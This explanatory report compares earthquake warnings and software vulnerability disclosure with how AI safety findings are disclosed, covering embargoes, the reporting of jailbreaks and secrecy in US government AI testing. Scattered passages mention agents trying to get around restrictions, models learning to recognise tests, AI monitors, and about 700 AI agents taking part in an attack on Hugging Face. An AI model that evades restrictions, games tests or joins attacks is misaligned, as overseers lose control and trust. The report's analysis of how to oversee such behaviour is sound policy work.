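Japan publishes forecasts even when a large earthquake is very unlikely. On 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in the south-west, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory for the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone that could produce a devastating earthquake and tsunami. The agency put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within a week at roughly one in several hundred.

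Officials asked people to check their emergency supplies and evacuation routes and otherwise carry on as normal. But The Independent reported panic buying of emergency food, cancelled events and closed businesses, which it blamed on the ambiguity of the warning. The advisory came in the middle of the summer holiday season, so resorts lost some of their best trading days of the year. The large earthquake did not happen, and the advisory ended after a week.

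Japan has a separate advisory system for its northern Pacific coast. The government introduced it in December 2022 because of the March 2011 disaster, when a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck two days before the magnitude 9 earthquake and tsunami that killed nearly 20,000 people. The government first used the system after the earthquake of 8 December 2025.

This time officials said that after an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the region, the chance of one of magnitude 8 or more within a week is about 1%, compared with about 0.1% in normal times, according to *Many in Japan Urged to Stay Ready to Evacuate after Aomori Quake* (Adnkronos, 2025). *Japan issues advisory for a possible megaquake following 7.5-magnitude temblor* (Nagy, 2025) reports that officials stressed the advisory was not a prediction. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan also told people that it was uncertain whether a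 large earthquake would occur.

The advice suited a 1% chance. Officials told people to be ready to leave immediately if the ground shook, but didn't ask anyone to evacuate in advance or railways to stop running. Ten months earlier, the Cabinet Office had issued a leaflet, *Off the Coast of Hokkaido and Sanriku Subsequent Earthquake Advisory* (2025), explaining what people should do if such an advisory came.

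A magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck nearby on 12 December, but no larger one struck before the advisory expired. It is hard to tell what harm the advisory itself did, because the first earthquake had already damaged roads and buildings. After the advisory's week ended, the government still urged people to stay prepared, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends* (2025).

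The agency issued a second northern advisory after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on 20 April 2026. It covered 182 municipalities and also ended after a week, as Jiji Press reported in *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026). If each advisory means a 1% chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake, there was a 98% chance that neither would be followed by one. Two quiet weeks are no reason to think the agency overstated the danger. People may still think so, given how extra false alarms affected the students in the road-salting game.

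Japan's experience supports publishing a low probability of an earthquake, but also shows that officials can't fully control how people respond. In August 2024, shops and event organisers took more expensive precautions than officials had asked for. Better preparation may have helped in the north, but the regions and seasons differ too much for a fair comparison.

### ShakeAlert's tiers

ShakeAlert, the early warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, has several tiers of recipients. The USGS runs the sensors and estimates each earthquake's magnitude and the shaking it will cause, and licensed partners deliver the alerts. Roman numerals in the table refer to the Modified Mercalli scale, which ranks shaking by its effects.

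| Who or what gets the alert | Minimum magnitude | Minimum expected shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic controls, such as train brakes | 4.0 | III (weak) |
| Phone apps such as MyShake | 4.5 | III (weak) |
| Android phones, full-screen alert | 4.5 | V (moderate) |
| Wireless Emergency Alerts, which reach nearly all phones in the area | 5.0 | IV (light) |

The State of California's current website, *California Earthquake Early Warning*, lists the thresholds for apps and emergency alerts. Those for automatic controls come from a June 2021 *FAQ* by Cal OES, the state's emergency office. Licensed partners can set higher thresholds if their users don't want alerts about weak shaking.

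These tiers depend mainly on how much harm a false alarm would do. Slowing a train unnecessarily causes a short delay, so a train can respond to weak evidence. SDAO's *Access ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning Messages for Automated Action*, a guide for local agencies in Oregon, says that an organisation's equipment must tolerate false, missed and late alerts, and that the automatic action must be unable to cause injury or damage. An emergency alert interrupts everyone in the area, including people who never signed up, and has to meet federal criteria for an imminent threat.

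Expertise matters much less. ShakeAlert's "evaluation partners" do resemble vetted experts, because these organisations may study the data but not act on it or pass on alerts. They are mostly deciding whether to become users themselves.

The emergency alert tells people that an earthquake has been detected and that they should drop, cover and hold on, but gives no magnitude, probability or error range. Earthquake alerts are the strongest case for giving the public only a conclusion, because people have no time to read anything else. Following the instruction takes 5 to 15 seconds, according to McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025) in *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*. The USGS also teaches the action in advance. Its *ShakeAlert—Communication, Education, Outreach and Technical Engagement Strategic Vision* quotes an earlier plan's warning that alerts are "useless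 if people do not know how to respond to them".

Low thresholds mean that many people get alerts about earthquakes they barely feel. In June 2026, the MyShake app alone sent about 597,000 alerts for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County, some to people as far away as Oakland. The USGS said the system had worked exactly as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026).

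Raising the threshold would reduce these unnecessary alerts, but other people would lose their warning. An earthquake's estimated size grows as the fault breaks, so a system that waits until it expects strong shaking will often alert people too late. McGuire and colleagues replayed recordings of past West Coast earthquakes and found that, of the places with at least moderately strong shaking, 32% would have had ten seconds' notice with alerts at level IV, but only 13% with alerts at level V.

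ShakeAlert also misses earthquakes. Between October 2019 and September 2023, 53 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more occurred within its area, and it sent alerts for 41. Of the other 12, it put seven in the wrong place and underestimated five. The Congressional Research Service points out that this miss rate of about 23% was more than twice the 10% that the system's standards allow. The public can know the miss rate because earthquakes can be counted independently of the alerts.

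### An alert for an earthquake that never happened

At 8:06 on the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. Phones sounded as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the reported epicentre (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*). The system had sometimes alerted too many people about real earthquakes, but its operations lead told KQED that this was its first completely false alert.

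The USGS cancelled the alert within minutes and explained the cause on 13 January in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Five seismometers had sent false readings, three because of faulty communications with Reno, one because it had broken down, and one, in a town, because it had picked up local noise.

ShakeAlert's fastest detection method needs data from at least four stations before it can issue an alert on its own. This protects well against separate faults, since four instruments will rarely fail in the same few seconds, but poorly against one fault that affects several instruments at once. AI testers face the same problem when they use near-identical prompts, or when several AI monitors built on the same model all raise the same alarm.

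Anyone can compare the false alert with the system's other results. A false alarm does less harm to a system's reputation when people can see how often it has been right. ShakeAlert automatically produces a one-page report for every message it issues, according to its *System Information* page. One report (ShakeAlert, 2024) covers a real earthquake in the same part of Nevada a year before the false alert. The system sent its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began and correctly estimated the magnitude at 5.7.

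### What most AI findings lack

An AI safety finding rarely comes with an instruction like "drop, cover and hold on", so readers may not know whether to stop using the model, check its work more carefully or do nothing. The August 2024 advisory suggests that people who are unsure how to respond may choose something expensive. A developer that publishes a weak warning could help by naming a precaution that is worth taking even if the warning is false, such as requiring a person's approval before the model deletes files or sends money.

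Companies that run AI agents could go further and respond automatically, as trains do when ShakeAlert triggers their brakes. A monitor could cut off an agent's internet access on weak evidence, because a false alarm would only interrupt the agent briefly. As with ShakeAlert, the automatic response would have to be harmless in itself. Suspending an agent while it writes a report would usually be safe, but suspending one halfway through a hospital's medication orders might not be.

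The lack of a record is harder to fix. Japan's 1% comes from counting what happened after earlier large earthquakes, and the faults that produced them are still there. AI models change too quickly for such counts, and there is no comparable list of past warnings and their outcomes. A probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore mostly a judgment, and publishing it like an earthquake forecast could make it look better supported than it is.

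Developers could start a forecasting record with more frequent events, such as their agents' attempts to get around a restriction. They could forecast the number of attempts during the next month of internal use and then publish the actual count. These forecasts would not show how likely a catastrophe is, but after a year or two readers would know whether events that a particular developer gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time.

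## What does software vulnerability disclosure show about telling insiders first?

Publishing a flaw in a program can help someone attack the people who use it, so security researchers usually tell the program's maker first and the public later. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Researchers have argued over its rules for decades, and several groups now want AI developers to adopt them.

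### From report to publication

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit, for example to read private files. Whoever finds one sends a private report to the vendor (the company or volunteer project responsible for the software) explaining how to reproduce it. The vendor confirms the flaw, works out which versions have it, and releases a patch, an update that fixes it. The finder then publishes the details so that users know why they need the patch and other specialists can check that it works.

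If the finder can't reach the vendor, or many vendors' products have the same flaw, a coordinator can help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center tries to verify a report before contacting the vendor, and may decline to help with a valid report if the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. CERT/CC also asks the vendor to check whether the report is accurate.

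CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for public disclosure 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, though CERT/CC can move the date for serious threats or difficult fixes. Before then, CERT/CC may inform anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including unaffected vendors and outside experts. If a vendor disputes CERT/CC's assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement too.

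Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products from Google and other companies, gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Until recently, the team also waited 30 days after a timely patch so that users could install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that the team was dropping this extra wait and would gradually shorten the 90-day deadline. AI helps attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so secrecy protects users for less time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives a similar reason for shortening the deadlines for flaws that its models find.

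| Organisation | Deadline now | Planned deadline | If attackers already exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | No change announced | Probably shorter |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 7 days |

Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening its disclosure deadline could expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared it would lead them to fix minor flaws with deadlines before more serious ones without deadlines, and cause some vendors to stop trying to meet deadlines at all. The team is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

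### Whether publication makes vendors fix flaws faster

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides the best-known evidence. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, and found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day while a flaw was secret, disclosure would raise that chance to about 2.5% and cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

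That result measures the effect of publication itself. Project Zero's record is better evidence about the effect of a deadline. Its researchers had let vendors choose when to publish for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months, according to Project Zero (2019). Under the deadline policy, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws on time by July 2025. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another released security updates twice as often. There was no comparison group, and some vendors apparently prioritized Project Zero's reports over other people's, so the gain for users was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

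A deadline works only if the finder is willing to publish an unfixed flaw. Project Zero used to argue that publishing one barely helped attackers, because anyone skilled enough to turn one of its reports into a working attack could have found another flaw instead. AI has weakened that argument by making it easier to turn a report into an attack. Silvanovich still sees short-term benefits in delaying publication, but expects them to shrink as attackers become more likely to find the flaw themselves.

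### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began telling the public about flaws much earlier. Willis (2025) explained that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but withhold the technical details until later.

Early notice was mainly meant to help companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chip maker may finish a fix months before a phone maker includes it in an update, and phone owners remain at risk until then. With early notice, the phone maker knows to ask the chip maker what fix is coming.

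Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) supported the pressure on vendors but cautioned that notices that don't indicate severity could cause needless panic. It also said Google isn't neutral because it can benefit when people lose confidence in a rival's product. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page gives readers one way to check for favouritism. On 3 November 2026, it listed six flaws that had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

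AI developers could announce safety findings in the same way, by publishing the model's name, the report date and the date when details will follow. But Willis could assume that most people know all complex software has flaws. A notice that someone had reported possible deception by a popular chatbot might cause much more alarm, and if the finding was weak, the tester might have to withdraw it a month later.

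### How Xen chooses who hears first

Some flaws affect so many companies that telling one vendor isn't enough. Xen is free software that lets one computer run many separate virtual machines. Cloud companies use it to rent out space on their servers. Xen's developers send advance warnings and patches to an embargo list, whose members agree to keep them secret until a set date.

Xen Project's *Security policy* offers early warnings to public hosting providers, companies that sell systems based on Xen, distributors of operating systems that support it, and very large users (as a rule of thumb, those with 300,000 guests). Small hosting companies can qualify too, under a rule change described in Xen Project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted* (2013). Members need to show that they run a real service and have a way to receive security reports, but nobody tests their expertise.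 They get the warnings early because they can use them to protect other people.

Xen's developers normally take one working week to prepare a warning and then give members two more before publication. During the embargo, members may tell their customers only that a flaw exists, its reference number and the planned publication date. The names of all members are public, and rejected applicants can appeal. Once an embargo ends, the security team discloses any controversial decisions it made in private.

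Many of these rules exist because of one difficult embargo in 2014. As news of an unpublished flaw spread, companies rushed to join the list. According to the policy's change log, 27 organisations joined between 26 September and 1 October, the day the details were published. Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014) describes staff searching applicants' websites during the crisis to check whether they used Xen. The rules also didn't make clear whether members could install the patch on their own servers before publication. Some did, while others waited and felt that their competitors had broken the embargo.

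Xen then required applicants to supply public evidence of their eligibility, and stopped letting its security team accept incomplete applications. It also explicitly allowed members to share fixes with one another, and now usually lets them install patches early. An AI developer that waits for an alarming result before deciding who counts as a vetted expert will probably face the same rush.

### What went wrong with Spectre and Meltdown

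Spectre and Meltdown were design flaws in most modern processors that could let a program read other programs' data. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about them in June 2017. Fixing them required changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services, so the team made a rare exception and let the embargo run for 216 days.

The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but the secret came out a week early. Linux developers work largely in public, and outsiders noticed them making unusually urgent changes to the code that protects memory. The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 2 January, and the companies confirmed it the next day.

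Many organisations that needed to respond were unprepared. Intel told Congress that it hadn't informed US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, before the flaws became public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some large customers earlier, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Smaller cloud providers such as Scaleway and Packet got no early warning and pooled what they could learn in a chat channel. In its first public notice, CERT/CC said the solution was to replace the processor, but it soon changed its advice to installing updates.

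Secrecy also made the fixes harder to write. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, later complained that Intel had forbidden the companies that distribute Linux to talk to one another, so they worked on separate solutions. Later in January, Intel told customers to stop installing some of its updates because they were making computers restart unexpectedly.

The embargo kept the details from most attackers for seven months, and immediate publication would have exposed nearly everyone. But Intel chose recipients partly by commercial relationship and left out people who could have protected users or tested the fixes. Project Zero generally opposes sharing its reports with third parties under embargo because it has seen this increase the risk of leaks, slow patches and lead to inconsistent choices about whom to include.

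### What governments do with early warnings

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The duty doesn't cover flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting.

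China's much broader rules, in force since September 2021, require vendors to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, even if no one is exploiting them. The rules also restrict publication before a fix is available and forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the vendor.

Officials who learn of an unfixed flaw can warn potential victims, but a spy agency could also use it to break into computers. The Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced how flaws reported under China's rules can reach bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to an increase in Chinese state hackers' use of unknown flaws. This evidence is circumstantial because it rests mainly on timing and links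 between agencies.

Other governments have the same temptation. According to news reports, the US National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling the company. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a month later the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. When the EU was drafting its law, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter warning that officials might misuse the reports or lose them to hackers.

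The same could happen with restricted AI findings. An agency that learns a model is unexpectedly good at hacking might want to use it as well as make it safe.

### Weak reports waste experts' time

Specialists can dismiss a false report without panicking, but reading it still takes time. The curl project develops a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid people who found vulnerabilities in the program, awarding more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026, largely because the project was receiving so many unfounded reports, many of which people had generated with AI and never checked.

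Stenberg says that more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability in earlier years, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. If three volunteers each spend an hour on every report, the team spends about 20 volunteer hours per real flaw at a rate of 15%, and 60 at a rate of 5%.

AI can also find real flaws. In autumn 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find dozens of bugs in curl, and Stenberg praised the results. Rogers had checked his findings before sending them, instead of leaving that work to the volunteers as other people had.

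Sending every low-confidence AI finding to vetted experts would create the same problem. The experts would have less time for strong findings and might begin to assume that the next report was false too. Testers could reduce the burden by repeating an experiment before reporting it and stating how many times they ran it.

### How Anthropic disclosed the flaws its models found

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company published totals and a few examples but withheld most details until users had installed patches.

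Confidentiality agreements originally limited what the partners could share with outsiders. Tech Brew reports that partners had asked for these agreements and that Anthropic later loosened them. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately objected to keeping findings inside a programme that excluded most of them.

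Anthropic also scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, including 3,225 that those firms had not reviewed, and maintainers had patched 629.

The models were less reliable about how serious a flaw was than about whether it existed. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. Some maintainers, already overwhelmed by poor AI-written reports from other people, asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly. The company now tries to agree on a pace before sending a large number to one project, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability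 disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

Outsiders can partly check this process through a public ledger. For each finding, Anthropic calculates a hash, a short code computed from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but changing a single word of the report would produce a different hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains what appears at each stage.

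| Stage | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and its date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the report's status, the date of discovery and any severity ratings |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the name of the project, the type of flaw and usually the full analysis |

When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. If the company withdraws a finding, the finding's hash stays in the ledger. The same method would suit an uncertain safety finding, because a developer couldn't quietly rewrite or delete a result that later became embarrassing. It can't show whether the finding is correct, or reveal findings the developer never entered.

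The ledger also doesn't force anyone to act quickly. The deadline is counted from when Anthropic sends a report, and many confirmed flaws were still unreported because its staff and partners lacked the capacity to report them. VulnCheck, a security company, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic has also missed its own publication deadlines. In November it acknowledged that it hadn't published some serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, and it gave those projects another 30 days.

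Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* criticized Anthropic for asking people to trust figures without the details behind them. The November dashboard gives outsiders more to examine, but they still can't check most of the findings that make up the totals.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

Glasswing used AI to find flaws in ordinary software. Flaws in AI models have no reporting system as well established as the one for software flaws, although an earlier Anthropic statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, proposed a system for developers to warn one another.

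Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a centre to pass reports to every affected company. Their form separates security vulnerabilities, which the reporter demonstrates, from broader hazards, for which the reporter supplies examples, the material needed to repeat the test and a statistical argument. This usefully extends the software model by giving researchers a way to report behaviour that occurs only some of the time.

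In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, researchers had to be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement that could stop them from discussing the problem even after the developer had fixed it. Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks was more open and required no such agreement. Barton-Cooper once emailed xAI a jailbreak that worked across many harmful subjects and received only an automated reply.

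Developers also grade the severity of these reports themselves, often by criteria that researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade them instead, alert all affected developers and governments at once, and let researchers publish a general account after a limited embargo. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers and governments, so he knows the problem well but has a professional interest in more outside testing.

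In July 2026, researchers at several US universities released FLARE-AI, which may be a first version of this system. The tool sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

### Findings with no proof and no patch

A jailbreak that works nearly every time is a lot like a software flaw. The developer can reproduce it, and publishing it too early would help attackers, so the Frontier Model Forum wants details of unpatched weaknesses kept private. Even here the comparison is imperfect. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

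A low-confidence finding is much harder to confirm. If a model misbehaves in 3% of runs and the developer tries 20 times to reproduce the behaviour, the developer has a 54% chance of never seeing it and might conclude in good faith that the report was false. A 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once would require 99 runs, and many more if the true rate was lower than the tester thought.

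Proving that the developer has fixed the problem is harder still. Even if the retrained model completed 1,000 runs without misbehaving, it could still misbehave in about 0.3% of runs. It might also have learned to recognise the test. If an embargo lasts until there is a fix, a finding like this could stay secret indefinitely, or until the developer decides that the model has improved enough.

A fixed publication date avoids this problem. Under the new rule in Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, details come out on day 90 whether the vendor released a patch on day 47 or never released one. Project Zero made the change partly because it kept having to negotiate with vendors over whether a flaw was really fixed. Such disputes would be even more common with AI models.

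Under Project Zero's previous policy, if a vendor called a flaw invalid or said it wouldn't fix it, the team also published the report, with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from dismissing a finding as too weak to act on while keeping it secret as too dangerous to publish.

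## What goes wrong when only insiders see the results?

A publication date protects the public only if whoever holds the results must meet it. The US government's AI testing centre used to publish many of its results voluntarily, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told it to stop. The dispute that followed is the best-documented case so far of a government restricting AI test results to insiders.

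### How US testing became more secret

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

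Trump also ordered a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model before everyone else. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, but fewer people would see the results.

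In a letter on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that foreign states might steal American technology or sabotage AI systems.

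The administration finished the testing framework around 1 August. On 4 August it went over the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, but had no plans to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). The day before, an official had told Axios that the government wouldn't share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified. On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official's remark.

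The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list.

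| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of government deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, which covers the legal authority for the framework | 7 | The privacy of government deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and commercial confidentiality |

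The national security exemption is for classified information, so the government's reply is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, unless the official was wrong or the government classified the framework later.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the testing centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two anonymous former officials. The centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more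 prominence and money.

The centre kept publishing research after June, although the Associated Press also wrote that it had stopped. NIST, the centre's parent institute, lists several later items, including work on two Chinese models, a joint project with the UK's AISI and guidance on responding to incidents. On 24 November the centre released a draft guide to uplift studies for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But it was telling the public much less about what its own tests of American models had found.

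### The national security reasons

There are serious reasons for secrecy. According to the *Journal*'s sources, the halt came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Even publishing only an evaluation's conclusion can help an attacker, because it shows which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but acknowledges that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

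These reasons all concern hazard, and they would apply equally to a result that was certainly true. They are good grounds for hiding an attack method or a test question, but much weaker grounds for hiding how many times the testers ran the test or how wide the error range was.

The UK's handling of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a government can publish conclusions about a dangerous model without revealing the methods. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and security experts cited them widely.

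### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk (the danger that AI systems escape human control) is too young for insiders to settle its questions in private. She says AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks the field needs far more concrete evidence, and that outside investigators should publish as much of theirs as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust the investigators' judgment on difficult scientific questions.

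She expects three benefits, one of which is that AI companies would learn from each other. Companies have tried to share evidence privately, but social and legal obstacles make this very difficult. Their researchers instead read competitors' papers and risk reports to find out how those companies train and monitor their models. These documents usually lack the detail researchers need to copy a method and see whether it works.

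Publication would let scientists outside the companies help set safety standards. These scientists could be harmed by a catastrophe but have much less to gain from faster progress than company staff do, so they would probably weigh safety against speed differently.

The third benefit is that other people could judge the evaluators. Nobody can tell whether an evaluator investigated a company properly if it announces only that the risk is low. Publishing the evidence and methods lets other scientists see which evaluators are competent, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

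Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible because evaluators have limited time and companies need to redact their intellectual property. METR's report on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report would be about as good as her own.

Her argument is strongest for low-confidence findings. When a model misbehaves in 90 of 100 runs, most people will read the result the same way, and the evaluator's judgment adds little. When it appears to misbehave in only 3, the conclusion depends largely on whether those runs show real misbehaviour or faults in the test, and outsiders can assess that only if they can see the transcripts.

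Her first benefit is the weak point, because details that would help a rival copy a safety method may also help it build a better product, and companies redact them for that reason. Anthropic did so in October 2026, when it withheld much of METR's evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Her argument also covers only loss of control. Publishing the full evidence on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would be harder to defend.

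### Selective release

A gatekeeper with an interest in the outcome can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of runs, and an agency carries out 20 separate tests of 100 runs each. Any one test has about a 5% chance of finding no misbehaviour at all, so the chance that at least one of the 20 comes out clean is

$$1 - (1 - 0.97^{100})^{20} \approx 62\%$$

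If the agency publishes only a clean test, readers will see 0 bad outcomes in 100 runs. All 20 tests together would show about 60 in 2,000, with a confidence interval of roughly 2.3% to 3.8%. Selecting one test can mislead readers this much only because each test is small. If each had 1,000 runs, the agency would almost never have a clean result to pick. A biased gatekeeper therefore has the most room to choose when findings are low-confidence.

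The US centre's publications after the reported halt look selective. The two models on NIST's list from that period, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both come from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which the centre published on 17 July, found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, that its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. The summary included a chart with 95% confidence intervals. So the centre still told the public about dangerous abilities, and about its own uncertainty, when the model was foreign.

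Outsiders can't tell whether the government published these reports to warn users or only to embarrass a rival country unless they know what else the centre tested. Either motive would have led to the same reports. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone could already download and test it. Secrecy would have protected nobody, while a warning could help businesses that were thinking of using it. There is also an innocent reason to treat an unreleased American model differently, since its developer can still fix it.

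### Experts who depend on the developer

Outside experts usually need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model, and an expert who offends the developer may not get access again. Government institutes also test models, but they too have relied largely on voluntary access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates this dependence when it says that safety claims about AI rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select.

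METR has admitted that it left out some unflattering claims, partly to protect its relationships with AI companies. This is the best evidence that depending on these companies affects what people publish. Less candid organisations may make similar choices without mentioning them.

But experts would know much less if they had no access. Protect Democracy's complaint cites the response to the Hugging Face attack as a model of openness. About six weeks after the attack, METR and Redwood published an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts, which showed that about 700 AI agents had taken part. OpenAI had invited both organizations in and could redact what they wrote, but the public still learned a great deal that embarrassed OpenAI.

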